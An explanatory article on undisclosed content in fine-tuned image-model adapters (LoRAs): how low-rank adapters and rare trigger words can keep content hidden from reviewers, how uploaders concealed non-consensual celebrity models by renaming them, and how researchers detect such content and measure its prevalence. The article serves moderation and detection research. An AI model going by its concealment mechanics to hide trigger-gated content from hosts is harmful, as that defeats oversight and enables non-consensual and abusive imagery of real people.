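# Undisclosed content in fine-tuned generative models: how it is hidden, how it can be found, and who should look

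## What is an adapter, and what can go undisclosed in one?

An adapter is a small file that changes what a generative model produces. It works on top of a base model, a large general system such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Someone who wants pictures in one illustrator's style, or of one cartoon character or living person, can make an adapter with a small set of example images and modest computing power instead of building a new model. Anyone who has the same base model can then use the adapter.

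People share these files through hosts, platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face that store other people's models and offer them for download. Each file comes with metadata: a description, tags, sample images and often a trigger word, which users include in a prompt to call up what the adapter learned. The uploader supplies most of the metadata, and it does not have to match what the adapter can do. An adapter described as a drawing style may also produce a real person's face, pornography or, at worst, child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Undisclosed content is anything an adapter was trained to produce that its metadata does not state. It is concealed content if the uploader hid it on purpose.

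### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, software takes an image, mixes in a known amount of random noise and has a neural network estimate that noise from the spoiled image. In symbols, the noisy image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t grows, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image is left. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes some of what the network predicts to be noise, and repeats. One picture takes many runs of the network, a cost that weighs on anyone who wants to check thousands of adapters by looking at their output.

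Doing this on every pixel is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder reduces each training image to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. A reduction factor of 8 turns an image 512 pixels wide into a grid 64 cells wide. The noising and denoising happen on that grid, and a decoder then turns the finished latent into a full-size image in a single pass.

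The prompt steers every denoising step. A text encoder first turns it into a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the denoising network, layers of a type called cross-attention match these tokens against the half-finished picture. Each layer has three weight matrices. W_Q turns every location in the picture into a query Q, while W_K and W_V turn every token into a key K and a value V. The layer then computes

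Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of location and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function converts each location's scores into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those weights, so a patch that draws mostly on the token "hat" becomes more like part of a hat.

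Software usually strengthens a prompt's effect by also predicting the noise for an empty prompt, then moving the real prompt's prediction further from the empty one. Adapters commonly change W_K or W_V, which changes how a given word affects the picture.

### A change stored as two thin matrices

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight and leaves the user with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which they developed for language models and which makers of image models then took up. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen. Training produces only a correction, ΔW, and the method requires this correction to be the product of two thin matrices:

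ΔW = BA

A layer that used to compute W₀x for an input x now computes W₀x + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the rank. Together, A and B contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers, whereas a full matrix contains d_in × d_out. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288, one forty-eighth as many. However, a rank-8 correction can respond to its input along at most eight directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model rarely requires many directions, and they found that on the language model GPT-3 a rank of one or two could suffice where the full matrix had a rank of 12,288.

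Image adapters mostly use somewhat higher ranks. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image adapters from a large host and could read the rank of about nine in ten. The table lists the most common ranks with the arithmetic for a 768 by 768 matrix.

| Rank | Numbers in B and A | Share of the full matrix | Share of adapters, Africa and colleagues |
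|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,144 | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| 8 | 12,288 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 16 | 24,576 | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| 32 | 49,152 | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| 64 | 98,304 | 16.7% | 5.2% |

The gap is wider in file sizes, because larger matrices save more and an adapter need not modify every layer. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists a rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 25 MB and the whole model at about 5 GB, 200 times as large. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions then take up about 354 GB, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 TB. Files this small let hobbyists publish adapters by the hundred thousand.

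An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, or close relatives of it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises images with a U-Net, a network that narrows in the middle and widens again. FLUX has no U-Net, so an adapter or detector built for one model won't run directly on the other. A user can also add BA permanently to W₀, which produces an ordinary full-size model with no separate adapter file to inspect. Anyone who has the exact base model can still recover the correction by subtracting W₀.

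### What the host receives

To upload an adapter, a user mostly fills in a form. Arc en Ciel, a smaller host, asks on its help page for a title, the file type, the base model, a summary that includes trigger words and the recommended strength, and preview images. It also expects hosted files to carry a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the result of a file scan. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on Civitai's whole public catalogue. They report that Civitai keeps similar information, along with download counts and a "person of interest" flag for models of real people. Adapters made up 94% of the 232,164 assets published there between November 2022 and January 2025, and about 4% were checkpoints, which are complete models that can generate images on their own.

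Training software writes some metadata into the adapter file. How much it writes depends largely on which program the uploader used. In the sample that Africa and colleagues collected, 21% of adapters came from a program that records training settings, information about the image set, and how often captions and trigger words occurred. Another 45% came from a program that records the base model, a step count and a single trigger word. Even the more detailed record may be inaccurate, because the uploader can alter the file.

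Trigger words are also a weak guide to what an adapter contains. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the trigger words listed on Civitai are not English words and that many correspond poorly to the sample images beside them. Training can tie content so closely to one word that a moderator who does not know the word may never see the content.

The host has more to examine than the web page its visitors see, because it holds the adapter's weights and can obtain the base model. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume that a moderator can read the weights and run the base model with and without the adapter, but has neither the training images nor a reliable description. This is a fair assumption for most uploads, since the small image sets used to train community adapters are mostly unpublished.

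Users often load several adapters together. The corrections add up, so one file can supply a face, another a pose and a third a style. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported that people combined models of specific real people from Civitai with the site's pornographic models to make non-consensual sexual images. Each file may be accurately described and contain nothing undisclosed. A host that checks uploads one at a time will not see the combination. The choice of base model matters in the same way. Most of the celebrity adapters discussed in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) were explicitly meant for use with pornographic image generators.

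### Declared, omitted, concealed and accidental

When a shared adapter produces something harmful or unexpected, it matters a great deal what the uploader knew and what the host could have read.

Some harmful adapters are openly declared. One of the thirty most downloaded on Civitai in January 2025, with 363,060 downloads, was called "Nudify XL: Better Bodies". Wagner and Cetinic point out that the name refers directly to altering photographs of clothed people to make them appear naked. Models of real people were just as easy to find. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 27,549 LoRAs among the Civitai models labelled "Celebrity".

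Those counts are out of date because Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported the ban, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation. In July 2025 Transformer still found adapters on Hugging Face that were openly labelled in their file names as making pornography of named actresses. Hugging Face removed some of them after the journalists sent it the links. Finding such files requires no detection method, since anyone can read the labels. The host is responsible for what it permits and for whether it acts on those labels.

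Other content goes unmentioned through **carelessness**, as can happen with automatic captioning. Training a LoRA requires a caption for every image, and many people use a tagging program because writing captions by hand is tedious. Several popular taggers take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit tags. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai and found that, among those with readable training captions, about half had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category. An uploader who never reads the captions may not know that the adapter has learned to associate such terms with its subject. This evidence is indirect, because Wagner and Cetinic did not compare the captions with the public descriptions, and a tag in the training record does not prove that the adapter can produce what the tag names. Yuan and colleagues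 believe that most problematic uploads come from ignorance or neglect, but they did not measure this. Carelessness raises the questions of how much an uploader should check before publishing and whether the host should read the training record when the uploader has not.

**Deliberate concealment** followed the Civitai ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) described how users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Neither Hugging Face nor a visitor could tell from those pages whom the models depicted, and a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about the archive could locate models through a separate website, which matched a model's old name, old link or hash to its new location and showed sample images.

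None of this required a technical trick inside the file. The reporter found the models using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted files and their hashes, and a host with the same list could search for exact copies automatically. Hashes can't identify a file that has never been listed or whose contents have changed. The uploader is clearly at fault in such a case, but it is harder to settle how thoroughly a host must check a file whose label gives no reason for suspicion.

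**Collateral change** is an unintended change in the model's behaviour caused by training. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that fine-tuning an image model on harmless data can bring back content that its developer had suppressed. The person doing the fine-tuning may not know this has happened.

Ordinary quality checks can miss such changes. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after modification in two ways. The first was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far two collections of images differ overall. The second used each model to generate 240 images of every class in a benchmark, averaged each class's images into a prototype, and tested how well the prototypes classified real images. If a model's images of frogs get worse, real frogs get misclassified. One method for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 left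 the FID low, at 3.6, but accuracy on the worst-hit class of everyday objects and animals fell by 18.9 points.

Adding a concept also had uneven effects. Across versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the team customised to ten different concepts, accuracy on a flower benchmark fell by an average of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.2. The study did not use ordinary LoRA training, so these figures do not carry over directly to the adapters on Civitai. The same mechanism plausibly applies to them, though, because a LoRA also changes weights that many concepts share.

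An uploader cannot disclose a change that nobody has noticed, and calling it undisclosed content would wrongly suggest that the uploader chose to hide it. Who should have tested for the change is still an open question. *Safety Alignment Backfires* assigns part of the remedy to whoever supplies the safety training. Under its proposal, the safety correction is kept in its own LoRA, the user's adapter is trained separately, and the two are merged only when the model runs. This protects people who want the safeguard, but someone who downloads the files to run at home can leave the safety adapter out.

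## Why can a small file of weights hold content that ordinary use does not show?

An adapter adds its correction ΔW to a layer every time the model runs, whatever the prompt. Its effect on the picture depends on the input that reaches the layer, and for many inputs the effect is close to zero. Content can therefore remain in the file for a long time without appearing in anyone's pictures.

Africa and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of an adapter that has learned one subject. The correction is the product of two vectors and a number:

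ΔW = γwaᵀ

Here a is a direction in the layer's input, w is a direction in its output, and γ sets the strength. For an input x, the adapter adds

ΔWx = γ(a · x)w

The dot product a · x measures how far the input x points along the cue a, which determines when the change takes effect. The vector w determines what the change adds. For example, in two dimensions, let a = (0, 1), w = (1, 0) and γ = 2, and let every input have length one.

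| Input x | Overlap a · x | What the adapter adds | Share of the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | none |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | all |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0) | six tenths |

In a cross-attention layer that reads the prompt, x is the text encoder's output for one token. Suppose (0, 1) stands for the word that calls up a particular person's face, and (1, 0) for "mountain". A reviewer who asks for mountains gets the same mountains the base model would produce. A hundred other requests would not reveal the face either, unless the vector for one of their tokens overlaps with a.

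Real inputs have far more than two dimensions, which leaves more room for content to go unnoticed. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces 768 numbers per token, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. Encodings of real words share features, so they often overlap more.

The model describes one layer, but a picture comes from many layers over many denoising steps, so a response of six tenths in one layer does not mean a face that is six tenths recognisable. The input is also not always a word. Africa and colleagues could identify the modified layers in some adapters, and about 85% of those adapters changed feed-forward or projection layers, whose input can include the half-finished picture. About half of the adapters with detailed training records also changed the text encoder, and so changed x itself. The gate explains why content can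 stay hidden, but we can't use it to predict exactly which prompts will reveal it.

### Reading cues and effects from the weights

A real correction rarely consists of a single cue and a single effect. The singular value decomposition is a standard way to break any matrix into such pairs. It describes the matrix as a set of separate channels. Each channel measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number, and sends it out along one direction of the output. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. In symbols,

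ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The right singular vectors v show which inputs the adapter responds to, the left singular vectors u show what it emits, and the singular values σ, sorted from largest to smallest, show how strongly. In the example above there is one channel, with v₁ = (0, 1), u₁ = (1, 0) and σ₁ = 2. For a general adapter, Qiu and colleagues write the size of the response as

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · x)² + σ₂²(v₂ · x)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ · x)²

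An input perpendicular to every v produces no response. Anyone who has the file can compute these vectors without producing a picture, but each vector is a list of numbers, so someone still has to interpret it.

Two experiments support this reading of the vectors. Qiu and colleagues used the right singular vectors to guide a search for prompts that reveal an adapter's content. They then used an image-comparison model to measure how far the resulting images were from the true subject, with 0 meaning the same direction in that model. The average distance was 0.114 for the two leading input directions, 0.334 for two random directions, and 0.398 for the two weakest. The cue is therefore concentrated in the leading directions, at least for the people and cartoon characters in this test, whose trigger words were readable names.

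Africa and colleagues compared the left and right singular vectors from the decomposition, as groundwork for a screen that uses the left ones. They trained 957 harmless adapters in seven subject categories and tested how well a simple classifier could tell the categories apart. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.979 with the leading left vector and 0.822 with the leading right vector. AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

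Their mathematics suggests one reason for the gap. LoRA training starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers. If the ideal correction has the form waᵀ, the first training step reproduces the direction w exactly but passes the cue a through the random matrix A, which distorts it. Later steps also train A, so this result applies only to the start of training. Another, simpler reason may be that different words can call up similar subjects, so adapters with similar effects need not have similar cues.

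### Why a few dozen images are enough

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for teaching an image model one particular pet or object. It needed only three to five photographs and about five minutes of training on one data-centre processor. The base model had already learned from its large training set how dogs look from many angles and in many poses, so the new photographs only had to supply what distinguishes a particular dog from other dogs.

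The captions followed the same division, pairing an identifier for the individual with an ordinary word for its class, as in "a [identifier] dog". The class word drew on what the model had already learned about dogs, and the identifier came to represent what was particular to this dog. Training took longer and gave worse results when the class word was wrong or missing.

The training arithmetic also favours whatever the images have in common. Each step changes the weights by the product of an output correction g and the input x that was present at the time. Africa and colleagues split the correction at step t into a part that always points along w and a remainder: g_t = λ_t w + ξ_t. Adding up the steps gives

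ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E, where a = Σ λ_t x_t

Here η is the step size and E collects the remainders. The cue is a weighted sum of the inputs present during training, and a small E gives the gating model. The shared part grows with every step, while remainders that point in different directions partly cancel. If the remainders were independent, the shared part would be a thousand times as large after a thousand steps as after one, but E would be only about 32 times as large.

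With very few training photographs, the details around the subject are not independent from one picture to the next. If the same sofa appears behind a dog in every picture, training can pick up the sofa as well as the dog. Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, gave less weight to the background during training for this reason. An uploader can therefore add content to an adapter by overlooking something that recurs in the images.

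The same study's method, Perfusion, stores a subject in about 100 KB. It makes a rank-one change to each cross-attention matrix it edits, which is close to the single-cue model above. It used an average of 6.5 images per subject. A single image also worked, but with slightly more overfitting, meaning that the output stuck too closely to the example. Human faces need only somewhat more images. For their test adapters, Qiu and colleagues collected between 19 and 46 web photographs of each of 19 public figures. Many people have that many photos of themselves online.

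### Trigger words

Any word can serve as a cue, but Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary English words such as "special" made poor identifiers, because training first had to separate them from their existing meanings. A rare string has few existing associations. In the gating model, its encoding points in a direction that everyday prompts seldom share, so the adapter responds weakly until someone types the string.

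A rare trigger is useful to honest makers. Someone who has taught a model what their own dog looks like usually still wants other dogs when they type "dog". A rare trigger is therefore not evidence of bad intent. However, as Africa and colleagues note, an adapter can also hide a harmful capability behind a trigger while looking benign in ordinary use.

The file's weights contain a direction, and any input that points far enough along it will produce some response, whether or not the input contains the trigger. Qiu and colleagues brought out an adapter's subject using prompts that contained only fragments of its trigger or related descriptions.

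### A style responds to almost everything

People who make an adapter for a person or an object usually tie it to a narrow cue, while a style adapter has to work on any subject. *UnZipLoRA* (2024), a method that learns a subject and a style from a single image, gives the subject a unique token plus a class word, and the style a general description such as "watercolor painting".

The training images for a style may show a harbour, a cat and an old man, so the sum Σ λ_t x_t in the formula for a runs over inputs with little in common. The sum keeps what these inputs share, and most other prompts share it too. In the two-dimensional example, a style's cue might be a = (0.71, 0.71), so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both receive about 0.71 of the full response. Qiu and colleagues saw this broad effect in their images, where an oil-painting adapter gave very different subjects the same brushwork and colouring.

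A reviewer will notice a style in almost any test picture because its cue is broad, while a person the same file can depict may be absent from all of them. If the file's page advertises a drawing style and every test picture shows it, the test confirms only that the file contains that style, not that it contains nothing else.

Researchers have tried to separate style from content inside the weights. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) trains content in the lower and middle layers, which it associates with structure and identity, and style in the higher layers, which it associates with texture. This is a design choice that adapters on a public host need not follow. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) attempts the same separation in language models. It trains one adapter on passages that are rich in content but neutral in style, then uses that adapter's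 leading input directions (its top right singular vectors) to estimate where content lies.

However, adapters trained on different concepts can overlap heavily in the input directions they use. *NP-LoRA* (2025) measured how much of a subject adapter's energy, meaning its squared strength, falls within the input directions used by a separately trained style adapter. Across randomly chosen pairs, the share was typically around 98%. This rules out the idea that each concept has its own input directions. It is still compatible with the finding that the leading directions reveal the subject, because two adapters can respond to nearly the same directions but weight them differently and produce different outputs.

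### Several concepts in one file

Nothing limits an adapter to one subject. The corrections for two or more concepts add up within the same matrix:

ΔW = γ₁w₁a₁ᵀ + γ₂w₂a₂ᵀ + …

An adapter of rank r can store up to r independent pairs of input cue and output change in each layer it modifies, so an adapter of rank 16, a common choice, can store up to sixteen per layer. The rank does not equal the number of concepts, because one concept can use several directions. If two concepts have perpendicular cues, a prompt that triggers the first shows no sign of the second, so finding one does not help a reviewer find the other.

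Overlapping cues interfere with each other. When Tewel and colleagues combined separately learned concepts in one model by simple addition, the pictures contained visual errors even if the prompt named only one concept. They suspected that the cues overlapped, particularly for concepts with related meanings. Their method, Perfusion, therefore suppresses weak matches by putting a threshold on each response. Ordinary LoRA has no such threshold, so every partial match produces a partial response.

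Overlap also makes the singular vectors harder to interpret, because the decomposition always returns perpendicular directions even if the cues are not perpendicular. For example, suppose two equally strong concepts have cues a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and perpendicular effects w₁ and w₂. The leading right singular vector lies halfway between the two cues, and the leading left singular vector is an equal mixture of the two effects. The first singular value is about 1.26 and the second is about 0.63. Someone who looked only at the leading pair would see a blend that matches neither concept. When one concept is much stronger than the other, the leading pair mostly describes the stronger one, and the weaker one appears further down the list.

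### Why related and unrelated content shifts too

Partial matches, like the one in the third row of the first table that gets six tenths of the response, also explain most collateral change. "Dog" and "a [identifier] dog" have similar encodings, so an adapter that responds to the second will usually respond somewhat to the first. The text encoder widens the effect because, as Tewel and colleagues point out, the other words in a prompt influence a word's encoding before it reaches the denoising network. Every encoding with some component along the cue changes accordingly.

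Ruiz and colleagues found that while a model was learning one subject through DreamBooth, it slowly lost the ability to generate others of the same class, which they called language drift. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every prompt containing "dog" produces the one dog in the training photographs.

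The effects extend beyond closely related concepts. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, taught a model ten concepts, one at a time, from five images each. They then used each altered model to classify real photographs by adding noise to a photograph and checking which class name helped the model predict that noise best. One method, DreamBooth, retrained the whole denoising network, while a second, Custom Diffusion, changed only the matrices W_K and W_V in cross-attention. The table gives average accuracy, with the drop for the worst-affected class in brackets.

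| Photographs | Base model | DreamBooth | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 81.6% | 75.9% (32.4 points) | 80.0% (17.0 points) |
| Pets | 86.9% | 82.6% (36.4 points) | 83.5% (33.6 points) |
| Flowers | 50.0% | 46.6% (64.0 points) | 47.7% (66.0 points) |
| Food | 71.1% | 65.5% (56.0 points) | 65.3% (56.0 points) |

None of the ten concepts was a flower or a dish. On another set of photographs, altered models mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops. Still, closely related concepts shifted more than distant ones, as the gating model predicts. The Custom Diffusion results are more relevant here because it changes the same two matrices as many adapters, although it does not restrict its changes to a low rank.

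Tewel and colleagues describe W_K as controlling where in the picture a word has its effect, and W_V as controlling what appears there. A change to W_K can therefore rearrange a scene, and a new word can draw attention across the whole image and crowd out the rest of the prompt.

One such side effect is that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of this. Hidden triggers also have side effects. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports that attacks on the text encoder distort neighbouring concepts even when the trigger is absent.

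DriftScope, which Laria and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2026, searches for the words that an adaptation has affected. It runs the base model and the altered model on the same prompt p from the same starting noise, and compares their attention maps, which record how strongly each word acts on each part of the picture:

D(p) = (1/S) Σₛ Σ_ℓ ‖A_base(p, zₛ) − A_altered(p, zₛ)‖₁

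The sums run over S noise samples zₛ and over the layers ℓ, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The software adjusts what fills the blank in a phrase such as "a photo of a …" to make D as large as possible. In the tests, it did this 500 times for each altered model and kept the five words that came up most often. The method needs no training images, but that many runs take a lot of computing.

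For a model that had learned one dog from five photographs, the words depended on the base model. They were "dog", "woman", "cat", "car" and "photo" with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and "bible", "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil" with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

There is strong evidence that unrelated content shifts, but only weak evidence that DriftScope can rank the shifts after a concept has been added. To check its lists, Laria and colleagues also had DriftScope find the words that had changed least, then compared images from the two models for both groups. With a method that removes a concept from a model, the groups differed clearly, with an average similarity between paired images of 0.88 for the most affected words and 0.96 for the least affected. With added concepts, the averages were 0.81 and 0.84 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 0.81 for both groups on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For a Stable Diffusion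 3.5 model that had learned a waterfall, "girl", "woman" and "vampire" appeared in both lists.

Even an accurate ranking would not identify what an adapter was made for, because the largest difference between two models may not be the one the maker intended. Qiu and colleagues make this objection to all methods that look for such differences. For example, nobody who read the five words for the dog model on Stable Diffusion 3.5 would guess that its training images showed a dog.

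## How often is the content of shared adapters undisclosed?

Nobody knows how often the content of shared adapters is undisclosed. Large studies have counted hundreds of thousands of adapters, but they relied on information recorded by uploaders, hosts and training programs. None tested a random sample to see what each adapter could produce and compared the results with the adapters' public pages.

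Most of the figures come from six studies, four of which examined hosts. The other two, *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), examined 4chan, an anonymous image forum where some users request and post AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Study | What it covered | Period | Where the information came from |
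|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cetinic | 221,304 adapters on Civitai | November 2022 to December 2024 | Flags, tags and file names; captions stored in popular files |
| *Deepfakes on Demand* | 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai; 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models on Civitai and Hugging Face | Up to December 2024 | Tags, names and descriptions |
| Yuan and colleagues | 100,200 adapters on Civitai | Published 2025 | Tags and trigger words |
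| Africa and colleagues | 63,288 adapters on one large, unnamed host | Published 2026 | Model pages and training records in the files |
| Medeiros and colleagues | 282,154 posts on 4chan | June to November 2025 | Text of the posts |
| Cui and colleagues | 80,366 posts on 4chan, with links to 4,216 models | January to March 2026 | Images, videos and text; model titles and descriptions |

### Adapters of real people

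Qiu and colleagues cite a figure of 33,804 out of 221,304 Civitai assets, or 15.27%, that target real individuals. The figure comes from Wagner and Cetinic, who collected the data through Civitai's API. All 221,304 assets are adapters, and the 33,804 are those with a "person of interest" flag, so they were already identified in Civitai's records as models of real people.

Wagner and Cetinic then tried to identify these people. They converted disguised spellings in the file names back into ordinary letters, extracted the names, and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept an entry only if at least two of the models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. After they merged duplicates, 8,243 individuals remained. This procedure can only recognise people with a public record, so it would miss most private individuals. The disguised spellings defeat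 a simple search for a name, even on an adapter that carries the flag. Some may have been only decorative, and the study does not report how many disguised spellings there were.

*Deepfakes on Demand* used the tag "Celebrity" instead and found 34,439 models with almost 15 million downloads. Both studies covered Civitai up to the end of 2024, so their counts probably overlap heavily and should not be added together.

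The often-repeated finding that 96% of such models target women comes from a smaller dataset in the same study. The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models, excluding those with few downloads. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and inferred that person's gender from the name. The 96% figure therefore applies to fairly popular Stable Diffusion and FLUX models whose pages made the subject recognisable.

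The study also reports that making such a model takes as few as 20 images and 15 minutes. The image count comes from model descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the time from a YouTube tutorial that assumed 24 GB of graphics memory. The researchers did not train any models to check these figures, but *DreamBooth* needed even fewer images and less time.

Each host's rules affect these counts. On Civitai, 18.5% of the models the researchers reviewed were meant to depict an identifiable person, compared with 3.8% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai then allowed models of real people as long as the page did not show them in a sexual context. It is impossible to tell from names and descriptions whether Hugging Face had fewer such models or its users were more careful about what they wrote.

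Counts of sexual content have the same problem. Of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 the tag "nsfw". Civitai prohibited pornographic images of celebrities, and *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that some uploaders hid their models' intended use to comply with its terms. This is plausible, but the researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test it.

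### Trigger words and training records

Most of the 100,200 Civitai adapters that Yuan and colleagues collected had no trigger word in their descriptions. A moderator testing one of these adapters has to guess what to type. The omission does not show that an adapter contains anything undisclosed, since a style adapter, for example, may not need a trigger word.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether their detection method could recognise a concept already associated with each of 690 adapters from Civitai, which they found through public tags such as "celebrity" and "cartoon". The experiment measured how well the method works and was not designed to find out how many adapters contain concepts other than the associated one.

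The survey by Africa and colleagues shows how much a host can learn from the files themselves. In the sample, 13,224 adapters (21%) had detailed training records, which the researchers searched for settings that could help someone hide content behind a trigger. Another 45% had only a minimal record.

| Setting in the training record | Share of the 13,224 adapters |
|---|---|
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
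| Rare trigger word, used on only a minority of the images | 1.9% |
| Regularisation (extra training that preserves the model's ordinary behaviour) | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and regularisation together | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

Africa and colleagues conclude that this overt form of hiding, which anyone can read from the metadata, is rare in their sample. Honest makers use both settings too, so the 22 adapters are not a count of concealed content. If makers chose the two settings independently, about 0.124 × 0.016 × 13,224 = 26 adapters would have both. The actual number is slightly lower, so there is no sign that people were combining the settings to hide something.

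The true number of concealed adapters could also be far higher than 22. Almost four fifths of the sample had no detailed record to search, and an uploader can delete or edit a record before publishing the file. Many kinds of concealment would not show up in the training settings, such as when someone trains an adapter of an actress with ordinary settings and uploads it as "Test model".

The captions in training records come closest to showing what an adapter contains that its page doesn't mention. Wagner and Cetinic also found terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors in roughly 5.6% of the popular Civitai models with readable captions, and the word "rape" in 2.1%.

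These percentages describe the training images' captions, which may contain errors from automatic tagging. Still, comparing the captions with the same models' public pages would be an easy way to find omissions, because it requires no image generation.

### Adapters on forums

Medeiros and colleagues collected 813 discussion threads from 4chan over 165 days and found 156 adapter files aimed at 141 female celebrities. They analysed the text without viewing the images. Software labelled most of the posts, using keywords to recognise resources such as adapters. It was more likely to miss a relevant post than to flag an irrelevant one, so the researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

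Some of these adapters would not appear in any host's catalogue. One user said that a well-known maker shared files only by torrent, where people download them from each other's computers. Others used file-sharing services or private messaging groups. Mentions of adapters and similar resources rose in July and August 2025, after Civitai banned models of real people in May. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban may have moved some sharing to 4chan. The rise is weak evidence for this because it came two months after the ban and did not last.

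Cui and colleagues studied a different 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Users linked to 4,216 models, of which publishers described 1,451 as sexual. These included 864 LoRAs of specific people, 98.6% of which targeted female celebrities (492 different women). The researchers used a language model to extract names and genders from the titles, so this count also covers only labelled adapters.

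Nearly all of the 1,451 sexual models were available from a single public archive. Almost everything there had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, and 63% had disappeared from the original host at least once but could still be downloaded. Counting only the models a host currently lists therefore misses many adapters that people can still obtain.

The finished images and videos in the same study differed greatly from the adapters. Of 24,105 sexual items, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. The exact share is uncertain because the classifier that made this distinction was right for 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. Cui and colleagues give three reasons why earlier research missed these people: there are very many of them and each appears in only a few items, the images rarely leave the thread where they were first posted, and private individuals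 get little press attention.

The adapters people publish under celebrities' names are therefore a poor guide to who is being harmed. This does not mean that half of all adapters of real people depict private individuals, because many current tools can make a sexual image or video from one photograph, without an adapter trained on that person.

The two forum studies also differ on whom users request images of. In the threads Medeiros and colleagues examined, 6,098 posts requested images of celebrities and only 190 requested images of private individuals. On the board Cui and colleagues examined, requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one. The communities may differ, but the studies also used different methods. A text-only analysis cannot recognise a request for images of a private individual if the post identifies that person only by a photograph.

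### Why labels cannot measure concealment

Most of the harm in these studies was openly labelled because the researchers found it by reading labels, so the studies don't show that most harmful adapters are openly labelled. Suppose a host has 1,000 adapters of real actresses, each with the actress's name in its title. If the host bans such models and every uploader changes the title to "Test model", the count in a study based on titles will fall from 1,000 to zero, even though the host still has all 1,000 adapters.

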